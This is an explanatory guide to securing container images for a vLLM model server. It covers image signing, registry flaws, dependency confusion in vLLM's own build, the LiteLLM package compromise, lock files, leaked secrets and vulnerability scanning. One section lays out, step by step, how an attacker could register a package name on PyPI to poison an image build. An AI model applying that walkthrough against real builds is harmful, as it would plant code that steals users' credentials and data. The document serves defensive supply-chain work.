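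In *Vulnerability Response*, NVIDIA commits not to publish NGC images with critical or high-severity flaws, except in documented cases, such as when no fix exists. It explains these exceptions in a VEX document, a machine-readable statement of whether a known flaw affects the product. Production branches get fixes monthly and long-term branches get them quarterly, while users of feature branches have to move to the next release to get them.

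NVIDIA also signs every image on NGC and publishes the key for checking the signatures. A signature proves that the key's holder vouched for a particular digest, so someone who stole only an account password could not produce one. NVIDIA promises signatures for images on NGC, but the vLLM build in the forum log fetched its NVIDIA base from Docker Hub. According to NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*, a paid AI Enterprise licence includes software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of an image's components, as well as VEX records and signing reports.

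The vLLM project's own image gets new features soonest. According to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), the project has released a version with 11 Docker images every two weeks since November 2025. Each release has to pass the full test suite, speed benchmarks and accuracy checks. These tests are good at finding a broken server but would probably miss a credential stealer that leaves the server working normally. vLLM's Docker instructions mention neither a signature nor an SBOM, and most of the examples use the "latest" tag.

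Cloud providers maintain similar images. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its series Deep Learning Containers and distributes the vLLM version through a public registry, as its *EC2 Deployment* shows. Under its *pre built containers support policy*, AWS stops patching an image 365 days after release, and users have to pull a new image to get each patch. In a notice of 28 April 2026, reproduced in *One stop shop for running AI/ML on AWS*, AWS said it could not guarantee security patches for its Ubuntu-based vLLM images because it had no licence for Ubuntu Pro, Canonical's extended maintenance service. It recommended its Amazon Linux-based images instead. A team choosing any Ubuntu-based image should ask the publisher whether it can guarantee security patches.

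The remaining candidates are hardened images, which publishers strip down and update often for security. Docker offers its Hardened Images free and charges for enterprise features. According to wellmaintained, a project that uses them, these images have 15 types of attestation, including an SBOM, VEX and a record of how Docker built each image. Chainguard, which specialises in hardened images, offers one for vLLM, called *vllm-openai*, but only to customers and people on a free trial. It comes with an SBOM and build records, and Chainguard warns that updates may take longer than usual because vLLM changes so quickly.

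| Starting point | New versions | Signature and SBOM | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Linux (Canonical's Ubuntu) | Regular operating system updates | Depends on the distributor | Tens of MB | Free, plus the work of building the stack |
| CUDA image (NVIDIA) | "Periodically" | Signature on NGC | About 3.9 GB to download for 12.6.1-devel | Free |
| NGC vLLM image (NVIDIA) | Monthly | Signature; SBOM with a licence | 9.46 GB to download | Free, with paid extras |
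| Official vLLM image (vLLM project) | Every two weeks | Neither in the Docker instructions | 12.64 GB in one user's report | Free |
| vLLM image (AWS) | Patches for 365 days | Neither in the deployment guide | Several GB | Free to download |
| Hardened image (Docker, Chainguard) | Frequent; Chainguard's vLLM image may lag | SBOM and build records | Small for a plain base, several GB with CUDA | Free from Docker; Chainguard's vLLM image is for customers |

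The sizes are only a rough guide, since the 12.64 GB is probably the unpacked size and NVIDIA lists compressed downloads.

### What minimal images leave out

Most hardened images are minimal, containing little beyond a program and the libraries it needs. A "distroless" image also lacks the usual tools of a Linux distribution, such as a shell and a package manager. Images with fewer packages usually have fewer CVEs, and removing tools can slow an intruder. Removing tools helps less in a model server than in most programs, because an attacker who can run Python code can already open files and network connections. It also gives little protection against poisoned code, which can bring its own tools.

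Some ordinary practices fail on these images. The sample Kubernetes deployment for vLLM starts the server through a shell, so on an image without one the team would have to call the program directly. The team's RUN line also needs a shell and a package installer. The usual solution is to install packages in a larger development image and copy the results into the minimal one. For debugging, an administrator has to attach a temporary container with the missing tools. Alpine is small and has a shell, but it uses a different C library from most Linux distributions, and PyTorch's prebuilt packages don't run on it.

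Chainguard says its minimal images typically have no shell, but the SBOM for its *vllm-openai* image lists bash and many Python packages. The image also includes gcc and NVIDIA's compiler because vLLM needs compilers at run time. To add audio support, Chainguard instructs users to run `pip install` inside the running container. On Kubernetes, packages installed this way would disappear whenever the cluster replaced the container, and a scan of the image would not cover them.

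Vendors often advertise hardened images as having no known vulnerabilities. In *Securing the ML supply chain with new Chainguard AI Images*, from around July 2023, Chainguard's chief executive, Lorenc, wrote that the company aimed for "zero-known CVE" through daily updates. Chainguard sells these images, and no outside test supports the target. The number of known vulnerabilities reported also depends on the day, the scanner and which flaws the vendor has marked as harmless. Chainguard's current page for the vLLM image uses the more cautious phrase "low-to-no CVEs".

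It is difficult to get this kind of software to zero known vulnerabilities, as a listing from the Linux company SUSE shows. Rancher's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3* describes a signed vLLM image built on one of SUSE's minimal bases. The scan results include a critical flaw in vLLM itself, fixed in version 0.14.1, and high-severity flaws in Python packages such as cryptography and protobuf. Shrinking the operating system could not remove any of these. One listing can't show how common such flaws are in hardened images, but SUSE had no reason to make its own product look worse.

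The team can run its own test by scanning a hardened image and the official one on the same day, with the same vLLM version and scanner, first with the vendor's VEX statements and then without. Docker has made part of this easier by publishing the rules behind its Hardened Images, which users can apply to their own images, as A'râbi (2026) explains in *Docker Security Dispatch*.

The invented team is choosing mainly between the NGC image and the official one. If the NGC image supports the team's model, it is safer, because its signature gives the team a check that does not depend on a registry account. If the team often needs support for new models within days of their release, it keeps the official image and relies more on its own registry. It should still replace `v0.11.0`, which is many releases old.

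### Allow-lists, mirrors and caches

An allow-list names the sources a team accepts images from. Listing whole registries is too broad, because a rule that allows Docker Hub also allows the mining images there. The team should list individual repositories, with one entry for vLLM's image and one for each tool in its build pipeline. This keeps out images with familiar names from unknown accounts, including any that a developer copies from a tutorial. Developers have to ask for a review when they need an image from a repository that isn't listed. An allow-list doesn't help if an attacker takes over a listed publisher, as happened with Trivy.

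A private mirror is a registry to which the team copies the images it has approved. The cluster pulls from the mirror, so moving a tag on Docker Hub doesn't affect the cluster until someone copies the new image. The mirror also keeps images that their publishers delete, such as old CUDA versions. Copying an image unchanged preserves its digest, so the team can compare its copy with the original. The team should copy the whole index or pin the manifest for its type of processor, because the index and the manifest have different digests.

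Running a mirror takes storage and staff time. At about 10 GB per image, storing one variant of every fortnightly vLLM release would take about 260 GB a year, or less where releases share layers. Somebody also has to watch for new releases, or the approved image will accumulate known flaws.

A pull-through cache is less work. It fetches an image from the public registry when someone first requests it and keeps a copy for later requests. Deployments can continue if Docker Hub is down, and the logs record who pulled which image. However, nobody reviews the images, so the cache will serve a poisoned one. Caches commonly check the public registry again when someone requests a tag, so they can also fetch a different image if the tag has been moved. The cache may still serve a bad image after its publisher has deleted it if the public registry is unreachable or the user requests the image by digest.

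The team should also keep its own list of bad digests, because malicious content removed elsewhere may become available again. A'râbi reports that GitHub disabled two malicious Actions in May 2026, but that they were accessible again in September with the malicious tags still in place. About 15,000 repositories depended on one of them.

### Waiting before admitting a new version

A waiting period gives other people time to discover a poisoned release. A team that admits images only after they have been public for seven days avoids attacks like the one on Trivy, whose malicious images were all gone within four days of the first push. Waiting also helps with ordinary mistakes. Luu writes that in May 2026 the vLLM project had to issue two emergency patches within days of releasing version 0.20.0. One fault broke a model on Blackwell GPUs, and the other greatly slowed a different model.

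The team should count the waiting period from when its own system first saw the image's digest, and restart it if the tag moves to a new digest. The image's creation date is unreliable because it comes from the configuration, where the builder can enter any date. Some security checks also finish only after publication. In the tag list for NVIDIA's *CUDA Deep Learning* base, the October and November 2026 images have signatures but no malware-scan result, while the September images have both.

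A seven-day wait does not catch every attack. The backdoored Debian images dated 11 March 2024 would have passed, because the XZ backdoor became public only on 29 March. A month's delay would have caught them, but with a new vLLM release every two weeks, the team would always be at least two versions behind. Waiting also works only if somebody else runs or inspects the image early. Security companies do much of this for popular images, but an obscure image may go unchecked.

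The delay does the most harm when the new version fixes a serious flaw. A team running SUSE's image with vLLM 0.13.0 would not want to wait a week for the fix in 0.14.1 if outsiders could reach the server. A sensible exception would let two named people admit a security fix early. They would first check that the publisher's advisory names the version and that the version matches a release in the source repository, then run it on a test machine with no secrets and restricted network access. These checks are imperfect, since the malicious Trivy 0.69.4 also had a matching release, and the attackers could have written a convincing advisory.

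A team can often respond to a flaw by taking in less new code than a full image update would bring. If the flaw is in a Python package, the team can keep its pinned base and upgrade only that package in its own image. If the flaw is in the vLLM server and only staff can reach it, temporarily turning off the affected feature may be safer than rushing to adopt a new image. The decision depends on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can reach it in this deployment, and how much unfamiliar code the update contains.

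### Controlling who can push

Anyone who can push to the private registry can bypass the review, so the team needs to protect the registry too. Many registries have an immutable-tag setting that blocks pushes to an existing tag. With it on, an attacker with a stolen token can't replace the approved `vllm-audio` image under its current tag, though the token may still allow new tags. The team then has to give every rebuild a new tag and can't rely on "latest".

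Publishers on public registries often move tags on purpose. NVIDIA updates CUDA tags to fix flaws, and the RAPIDS project, which develops GPU data-science libraries, announced a single rolling tag for each major CUDA version within a release (RAPIDS, 2025). A changed digest is therefore a reason to inspect the image, but isn't by itself evidence of an attack.

Push tokens should be short-lived and carry as few permissions as possible. The build pipeline's token needs to write to one repository, but doesn't need to delete images or change settings. The cluster needs only read access. The team should also run its scanner in a separate job without the push token, so that a poisoned scanner can't steal it. This takes more work to set up, and a token with too few permissions may block a release.

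Permanent tokens are risky because people forget about them. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports 199 working credentials in Docker Hub images, 81 of them for AI services. Two development images for Apache projects contained GitHub tokens with no expiry date, which could be used to change source code wherever their owners had write access. A build system can avoid storing such a token by proving its identity to the registry at the start of each job to get a temporary one. *Docker Hub OIDC Closes Last Long-Lived Credential Gap in GitHub Actions* describes this login for Docker Hub. Malware in the job could still use the temporary token, but only until it expired.

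The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave similar advice in its *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190, September 2017). NIST recommends encrypted connections to registries, authentication for every push, and push access only for people whose work requires it. It also tells organisations to remove outdated images and deploy specific versions, since the tag "latest" doesn't guarantee that an image is up to date. This advice still holds, but because the KICS attackers overwrote version tags in 2026, organisations should now identify a specific version by its digest.

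### When the registry itself fails

On 30 September 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Hub, CVE-2026-105445, that put publishers at risk even if they handled their tokens carefully. The flaw was in the feature that turns a personal account into an organisation. Users need this feature because Docker Hub can't move a repository between accounts. During the conversion, the user names an existing account as the new organisation's owner.

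From 26 August 2024, the conversion also transferred the old account's access tokens to the named owner (Lechner, 2026, *Docker Hub Security Advisory*). Docker Hub changed each token's recorded owner but not its secret. An attacker could therefore create an account, generate a token, and convert the account, naming a victim as the owner. The attacker still knew the secret, and the registry now accepted the token as the victim's. Docker Hub neither asked the victim to confirm nor sent a notification.

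The attacker could then use the token to pull, push or delete images wherever the victim had access, within the permission level the attacker had chosen when creating it. The token gave no access to the website or the victim's password. A publisher who used two-factor authentication and had never leaked a token could still have been exposed.

Docker deployed the fix less than four hours after two outside researchers, Peter Molnar and Krisztian Hozak, reported the flaw, which had been open for a little over two years. Docker checked all the conversions from that period and about 304,000 pushes made with transferred tokens, and found no evidence of exploitation, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw That Let One User Push Images* (2026). All the pushes went to repositories of the converted organisation or its named owner, and both accounts usually belonged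 to the same person or team. Where Docker could not confirm this, it analysed the highest-risk public images and found no malware. This is fairly strong evidence that nobody exploited the flaw to push malicious images, though it rests on Docker's own review.

Private registries have such flaws too. In November 2026, Red Hat disclosed CVE-2026-123710 in Quay, registry software that companies can run themselves. An attacker could add a key to the list that Quay trusts for signing access tokens, then read or overwrite images in every repository. The attacker didn't need an account if Quay had its default settings, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw Lets Attackers Read and Overwrite All Private* (2026). Changing passwords didn't remove the added key. Any Quay server that an untrusted user could reach was at risk, including internal ones.

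If the invented team ran Quay, it would need to install the fix, restrict network access to the registry and check for unknown keys. It should also keep its list of approved digests outside the registry, for example in the source repository with its deployment files. An attacker who overwrote a tag in Quay could still stop the team from deploying, but a cluster that requested the recorded digest would reject the replacement image.

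## Building on the base without letting in other code

The hypothetical team now has an approved vLLM image in its private registry and a record of the image's digest. It still has to add the audio packages, and every package it installs contains code from another publisher. A careful build downloads only files the team has chosen and leaves no passwords in the image.

### A weak build file and its correction

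Suppose the team also needs `meeting-audio`, an in-house Python package that splits long recordings into pieces. The company keeps it on its own package index, a server from which installers such as pip and uv download packages. The other audio packages come from PyPI, the main public index. A developer in a hurry might write this:

```
FROM vllm/vllm-openai:latest
ARG INDEX_URL
COPY . /app
RUN uv pip install --system "vllm[audio]" meeting-audio \
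    --extra-index-url "$INDEX_URL" \
    --index-strategy unsafe-best-match
RUN rm /app/.env
```

INDEX_URL is the address of the company's index, including a password. The `.env` file in the developer's project folder contains the Hugging Face token.

Some published build files can produce different software when run on different days. One child image in vLLM's Docker instructions starts from the "latest" tag and installs the current development code of Transformers, a Hugging Face library, from its source repository. A user's build file in the NVIDIA forum thread *Run VLLM in Spark* installs pre-release packages, copies vLLM's source code and merges a proposed change into it.

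The corrected file is longer:

```
FROM registry.example/vllm-openai@sha256:DIGEST AS base

FROM base AS fetch
COPY requirements.lock /tmp/requirements.lock
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=index_url \
    PIP_INDEX_URL="$(cat /run/secrets/index_url)" \
    python3 -m pip download --no-deps --only-binary=:all: \
    --require-hashes -r /tmp/requirements.lock -d /wheels

FROM base
COPY requirements.lock /tmp/requirements.lock
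RUN --mount=type=bind,from=fetch,source=/wheels,target=/wheels \
    uv pip install --system --no-deps --no-index \
    --find-links /wheels --require-hashes -r /tmp/requirements.lock
COPY settings.yaml /opt/settings.yaml
```

The team builds it with this command:

```
docker buildx build --secret id=index_url,src=index_url.txt \
    --sbom=true --push -t registry.example/vllm-audio:2026-12-05 .
```

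The build has three stages, each starting with a FROM line. The `base` stage specifies the team's own copy of the vLLM image by digest. The `fetch` stage downloads the packages on the team's list but installs nothing. The last stage starts again from the clean base and installs the downloaded files without using a package index. Only the last stage becomes the finished image.

The vLLM project also builds its image in stages. Luu describes one stage that contains NVIDIA's compilers, another that uses them to build vLLM's packages, and a third that installs those packages. If `meeting-audio` needed compiling, the team could compile it in a separate stage and keep its source code out of the finished image. In most projects this would keep compilers out too, but the vLLM base already contains them.

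### Locking versions and hashes

The file `requirements.lock` lists every package the team adds, including packages that other packages depend on. Each entry gives an exact version and the hash of the file to install:

```
soundfile==0.13.1 --hash=sha256:HASH
```

To create the list, the team starts a container from the pinned base and runs a tool such as pip-compile, giving it the package versions already in the base. The tool works out a compatible set and records the hashes. The team then removes the base's packages from the list. With `--require-hashes`, the installer rejects any file whose content doesn't match, and with `--no-deps` it adds nothing that isn't on the list. `--only-binary` blocks source packages, which can run their own build scripts while pip prepares them.

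The vLLM project adopted lock files because of breakages. According to Luu, a test would pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday, and hours later the developers would discover that the build had installed a new version of FlashInfer or another package. The project now uses pip-compile to fix the version of every package in its test system, and such breakages are no longer a regular problem. Luu mentions only versions, which are enough to prevent accidental upgrades. The hash matters more against an attacker, because anyone can upload a different file with the same version number to another index.

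Operating system packages are harder to lock. Ubuntu's package servers usually drop superseded versions, so a build that requires an old one eventually fails. The team avoids the problem here because the prebuilt `soundfile` package includes the audio library it needs.

A lock file covers only what the build installs. *Uncontained Danger* (Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis, 2025) points out that anything an image depends on outside itself gives attackers an opportunity. A container with a pinned digest can still download something different each time it starts. For example, vLLM's installation instructions now include the command `vllm download-kernels`, which fetches precompiled GPU code for FlashInfer after the packages are installed. If the team needs that code, it should download it during the build and check its hash. It should also request the model weights by exact revision.

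### Dependency confusion in vLLM's own build

An installer that searches several indexes can install a stranger's package that has the same name as the intended one, a problem called dependency confusion. NVD's *CVE-2026-54232 Detail* (2026) describes such a flaw in the build file for vLLM's images before version 0.22.1.

The package at issue was `flashinfer-jit-cache`, which contains precompiled GPU code for FlashInfer. The build installed it from the FlashInfer project's own index with `--extra-index-url`, which adds an index but keeps PyPI in the search. According to NVD, nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI. The build file also set uv's index strategy to "unsafe-best-match" for every install step.

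By default, uv would have avoided the problem. It searches extra indexes before PyPI and stops at the first one that has a package with the right name, so it would have used FlashInfer's index. With "unsafe-best-match", uv compares the versions on all the indexes and takes the best match. Developers sometimes choose this setting because PyTorch's index also has copies of common packages, often old ones, and the default would limit uv to those.

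An attack would have gone like this:

1. The attacker opens a PyPI account and registers `flashinfer-jit-cache`. PyPI gives a free name to whoever asks first and doesn't check who uses it on other indexes.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package as version 0.6.11.post2, the version NVD names.
3. Someone builds the vLLM image. The installer finds the name on both indexes and accepts the attacker's file.
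4. If the file is a source package, its build script runs immediately. If it's a prebuilt package, it can add a file that runs the next time Python starts.
5. The code runs as root, the usual account for build steps, and can change anything in the image. The build then finishes normally.

Every container started from that image would have contained the attacker's code, with access to users' prompts, API credentials and the model. Pinning an exact version would not have helped, since the attacker chooses the upload's version number. A hash in a lock file would have stopped the installation, as would `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI instead of adding to it. The build file in the Spark thread uses that option for this package.

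Someone had taken the name by the time NVD published its entry on 22 June 2026. PyPI (2026) lists one upload, version 0.1.0, on 6 March, with the author address sectest@example.com. PyPI's *flashinfer jit cache* shows a 1.5 kB file with the description "sec-test". This looks like a researcher testing the weakness or reserving the name, but the uploader is unknown. A build asking for version 0.6.11.post2 would not have chosen the upload, because its version number was far lower. PyPI then quarantined the project, so nobody could install it and its owner could not upload anything else.

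Version 0.22.1 of vLLM stopped installing the package through the extra index. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.22.1*, list this under build changes as a fix for image builds while the package is in quarantine. That suggests the quarantine had been breaking vLLM's builds, and therefore that the installer was looking for the package on PyPI. The change isn't labelled as a security fix, so a team checking release notes for urgent updates could easily have missed it.

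Red Hat reports in *CVE-2026-54232* that it has no evidence that anyone compromised the images it shipped. It includes the package in some of its AI products and marked those images for a review of how it built them. Its statement doesn't cover the vLLM project's images, but the single harmless-looking upload on PyPI suggests that no one compromised those either.

Red Hat also explains that the flaw doesn't let anyone attack a running vLLM server, which is partly why it scores the flaw's severity at 5.7, while the public CVE record gives 8.8. An image built before the fix is safe from this flaw if no attacker's package got into it, but rebuilding from the old source code could let one in. OSV's *CVE-2026-54232* (2026) lists every vLLM version before 0.22.1 as affected, back to the first, because OSV has no record of when the flaw began. That range includes the invented team's original v0.11.0,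 but this alone doesn't mean the team's image is poisoned.

The weak build file has the same flaw as vLLM's. Anyone who learned the name `meeting-audio`, perhaps from a leaked log, could register it on PyPI. Adding a public index for GPU packages brings a similar risk, and several guides, including AMD's *FlashInfer on ROCm installation*, tell users to do so. In the corrected file, pip uses only the company's index, which also passes on packages from PyPI. The company has to configure that index never to look up in-house names on PyPI, or the index itself could serve an attacker's package. If a team needs several indexes, it can tell uv which one to use for each package.

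Settings in the base can undo this work. The older copy of vLLM's build file in the forum thread *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version* sets "unsafe-best-match" in an ENV line, and child images can inherit such variables. The team should check its base for environment variables that begin with UV or PIP.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Dependency confusion relies on a lookalike package, but attackers can also poison the real one. LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, had more than 480 million downloads by March 2026. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

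LiteLLM's maintainers traced the attack to their own security scanning. Their pipeline installed Trivy with a command that always fetched the newest version, which during the Trivy compromise was the malicious 0.69.4. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists two other causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. The malicious scanner could therefore read release credentials that a scanner doesn't need. The attackers apparently used them to upload straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

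Both versions contained malware that stole cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens. In 1.82.7, it was in `proxy_server.py` and ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file, so the malware ran whenever Python started. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that if the malware found a Kubernetes token, it also tried to start a privileged container on every machine in the cluster.

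Reports differ on how long the packages were available because some count until PyPI quarantined them and others until they were deleted. Attackers uploaded the first version at 10:39 UTC. About 40 minutes later, the quarantine stopped further installations from PyPI. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, a little over five hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected. The longer window is better for an investigation because a company's own package cache could have kept supplying a malicious version after the quarantine.

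People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected. LiteLLM says the image is built with dependencies pinned in a `requirements.txt` file and doesn't rely on the compromised PyPI packages. Pinning was only part of the reason these users were safe. The exposed credentials included those for publishing Docker images, so the attackers might have been able to poison the official image directly, and pinned Python packages would not have protected users from that.

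Suppose `meeting-audio` depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. Running the weak build file at 11:00 UTC that day would have installed a malicious version. The corrected file would have specified an older version by its hash. That build might still have failed, because Korolevski and Polkovnychenko report that PyPI quarantined every version of LiteLLM, including the clean ones. A company index that keeps copies of approved packages avoids this interruption.

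A lock file gives no protection if the team creates it while a malicious version is available. A developer who updated the lock at 11:00 would have recorded the malicious file with a valid hash. The waiting period for new images should therefore apply to packages too, and Dholakia and Jaff plan one for LiteLLM's own dependencies. Serving engines need the same caution as small libraries. Satou (2026) reports in *TeamPCP strikes again* that attackers compromised three versions of Xinference, another package for serving models, in April 2026.

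The team should pin the tools in its pipeline as carefully as the packages in its image. LiteLLM responded by pinning Trivy to version 0.69.3, but the commands that Korolevski and Polkovnychenko reproduce don't check the downloaded file's hash. An attacker who replaced the file in that release could still get malicious code into the pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff say they are moving to verified hashes.

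### Keeping pinned versions up to date

People usually object to pinning because it preserves old flaws and the release of a newer image doesn't trigger a warning by itself. Teams that follow "latest" at least get fixes whenever they rebuild.

The solution is to automate the search for updates and leave the decision to a person. Tools such as Renovate and Dependabot can watch for new versions and propose a change to the build file. The invented team could schedule a weekly job that does the following:

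1. Look up the current digest of the vLLM release it follows, and the newest package versions that have passed the waiting period.
2. Propose a change containing the new digest and lock file.
3. Build the image from that change, scan it, start the server on a test machine and transcribe a sample recording.
4. Show a reviewer the test results and a list of the packages that changed.

The vLLM project does something similar. Luu writes that it periodically renews its lock files and then runs its full test suite, which had 266 jobs at the time of writing. A small team can't run that many tests, but it only has to test its own model on its own GPUs.

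Because malware can pass such tests, the reviewer should look for unexpected changes, such as a package nobody asked for or a release with no matching source code. If the job accepts every update that passes the tests, the team is back to following "latest" with a few days' delay. Reviewers may start approving proposals without reading them if too many arrive. Grouping routine updates weekly and handling urgent security fixes separately keeps the number manageable.

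To save time, build tools cache layers from earlier builds and reuse them, including layers with installed packages. A cached layer can therefore keep an old flaw, or carry a poisoned package into later images after the public index has deleted it. After the KICS attack, Docker similarly told users to clear malicious images from their caches because a clean pull would not remove them. The team should rebuild without the cache occasionally, and always after finding a bad package. It should also restrict who can write to a shared cache. In vLLM's system, every build machine can read the cache of compiled code, but only machines building the main branch can add to it. This stops an outsider from using a proposed change to plant compiled code that a later release would use.

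### Keeping secrets out of layers

The weak build file leaks two secrets. `COPY . /app` copies the whole project folder, including the Hugging Face token, into a layer. The later `rm` only hides the token file, so anyone with the image can still read it. The index password is in the image's build history because the install command uses the build argument that contains it.

In the corrected file, a secret mount makes the index address and its password available only during a single instruction, without storing them in a layer. The command could still leak the password by printing or saving it. Malicious code running in the same step could also read it, which is another reason to refuse source packages there. The final stage copies only the lock file and the settings file. The Hugging Face token should not be in the build, since Kubernetes supplies it when the server starts.

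In a study published in November 2026, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured how quickly attackers find leaked keys. They spent four months publishing 300 decoy images on eight public registries. The images were copies of the official image for nginx, a web server, with working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic added. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes the results.

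The researchers put the first 100 images on Docker Hub without advertising them. The fastest use of an AWS key came 7.86 seconds after they pushed the image. The median was 51 seconds, and within 15 minutes someone had tried every key. Docker Hub's pull count lags by five to six minutes, so a publisher watching it would usually have noticed too late.

The bots hardly ever ran the images. The researchers had planted hidden alarms that would go off if anyone started a container, and none went off in the first round. They concluded that the bots watch Docker Hub's list of new images, use each image's build history to pick out the layers likely to contain credentials, and download only those layers. A line such as `COPY .env` in the build history may therefore help a bot find the secret.

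Almost every bot first queried AWS to find out which account the key belonged to, and about half of the internet addresses did nothing more. The OpenAI keys were used in short bursts and then not at all for weeks. About a month after the last push, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves check keys and then resell them. A leaked key is therefore unsafe even if it seems unused, and its owner should cancel it straight away.

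Restricting a key's permissions helped. In the second round, the researchers limited some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody used those to consume tokens. A limited key can still be valuable to an attacker if its remaining permissions give access to something important.

How often real images contain live secrets is less certain:

| Study | Finding | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* | 8.5% of 337,171 images | Private keys and API secrets |
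| Morag | More than 10,000 images | Leaked secrets |
| Kapelinski and colleagues | 76.9% of images | Text matching a pattern for secrets |

Kapelinski and colleagues show why their own figure is so high. Of the 1,100 matches they checked, only three were plausible live credentials, and the rest were mostly example keys, test files and material that was already public. The 8.5% in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* comes from Docker Hub and thousands of private registries. In *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, Morag (2025) tried to confirm which leaked credentials were real. Techzine reports that keys for AI services were the most common in that study, with almost 4,000 exposed.

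The invented team's registry is private, so the bots in the Stony Brook study would not find its images. But anyone who can pull an image, including a contractor or an attacker with a stolen read-only token, can read any secrets in it. Someone may also make an image public by mistake. The team should run a secret scanner before each push and expect most of its alarms to be false.

### Making an SBOM

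The `--sbom=true` option in the team's build command produces a software bill of materials. After the last build stage finishes, a scanner searches that stage's file system for the records package managers leave. Ubuntu keeps a database of installed packages, and each Python package normally has a folder with its name and version. The scanner lists each component it finds, and the build tool stores the list in the registry with the image. The build tool can also attach a provenance attestation, a record of the source and build system used to make the image.

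The lock file lists only the team's additions, but the SBOM covers the whole finished image, including the Ubuntu packages and all the Python packages that the vLLM project installed. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a company with an SBOM for every image could have searched the SBOMs for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 in minutes. Without SBOMs, staff would have had to open each image or trust build files that don't show which versions the installer chose.

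An SBOM can be incomplete. For example, the `soundfile` package contains a copy of the audio library libsndfile, and a scanner that reads only package records may list `soundfile` but miss libsndfile. Software that a developer copied in by hand may have no package record at all. The SBOM also leaves out anything the container downloads after it starts, such as the model weights.

The SBOM can also be misleading, because the scanner relies on records inside the image. If an attacker altered PyTorch in the base without changing its version number, the SBOM would list an ordinary PyTorch. Comparing each new SBOM with the previous one can still reveal clumsier tampering. If the team changed only `meeting-audio` and the new SBOM contains a package nobody recognises, the team should find out where that package came from before deploying the image.

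## Scanning an image for known vulnerabilities and judging the results

The hypothetical team has built its `vllm-audio` image and has an SBOM for it. Before approving the image for the cluster, the team checks it for known vulnerabilities. A scanner can usually list findings in minutes, but deciding which ones should stop a deployment takes longer because the list will include harmless entries and omit some real flaws.

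### How a scanner works

A typical scanner works in four steps:

1. It unpacks the image's layers and combines them into the file system that a running container would have. If a later layer replaced a library, the scanner looks at the replacement.
2. It lists the packages in that file system, using the same records as an SBOM tool.
3. It looks up each package's name and version in one or more vulnerability databases. An entry gives the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw, if there is one.
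4. It reports every match with a severity, usually low, medium, high or critical, which it takes from the database or the Linux distributor.

A scanner would detect the diskcache flaw in Intel's vLLM image by finding a folder named `diskcache-5.6.3.dist-info` and a database entry covering version 5.6.3, without examining or running diskcache's code. The same flaw appears, rated medium severity, in the June 2026 scan results for Chainguard's *tritonserver-vllm-backend*, an image that runs vLLM inside NVIDIA's Triton server.

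### Where the matching fails

A scanner that relies on package records can miss code that has no record of its own. Developers sometimes copy another project's source code into theirs (vendoring) or link a library statically, which puts its compiled code inside the program file. For example, vLLM's compiled files contain code from CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library for matrix arithmetic, but the package record lists only vLLM. A scanner would probably miss a flaw in CUTLASS unless somebody also published it as a flaw in vLLM. Go programs are easier to check because the Go compiler normally stores a list of libraries in each program, which scanners can read.

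Backported fixes cause false alarms. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, usually fixes a flaw in a library by patching the old version instead of moving to a new one. Ubuntu 24.04 still has OpenSSL 3.0.13, for instance, and each fix changes only the suffix after that number. A scanner that compares 3.0.13 with the OpenSSL project's list of fixed versions will report flaws that Canonical has already fixed. Good scanners avoid this by using Canonical's own data for its packages. But vLLM's build gets Python from the separate deadsnakes archive, and Canonical's data may not describe that copy correctly.

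Like an SBOM, a scan can miss programs copied into the image by hand. If a developer has deleted the package database to save space, the scan returns few or no findings, which looks like a good result.

Scanners can also miss flaws in GPU libraries. CUDA components are installed in a vLLM image as Ubuntu packages from NVIDIA or as Python packages such as `nvidia-cublas-cu12`. NVIDIA often announces flaws for a whole product, such as the CUDA Toolkit, and a scanner finds them only if someone has linked the product to the individual package names. The team should therefore check its CUDA version against NVIDIA's security bulletins by hand. It has to check the GPU driver and the Linux kernel separately because both are on the host machine.

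A scanner finds only published flaws, even if it matches every package correctly. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the Python packages behind 52 open-source language-model projects and collected 890 flaws. Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages generally. Scans would have missed them during that time. Many of the projects date from around 2021 and contain research code, so the figure might differ for a serving engine.

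### How much scanners disagree

In August 2026, Kapelinski and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the scanner. Their system, ChimangoScan, ran six scanners on the latest image from each of the 52,895 repositories in their survey. Those repositories account for 84.7% of all recorded pulls. Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner looked for vulnerable packages, using different databases. Syft listed components, Dockle checked for unsafe settings, and TruffleHog searched for secrets. Running all six took a median of 117 seconds per image. A vLLM image would take longer because it is larger than most.

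Of all the images, 96.3% had at least one known vulnerability and 93.4% had a critical one. The number of times an image had been pulled had almost no correlation with its number of vulnerabilities. The date of its last update was a better indicator, as images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for older ones.

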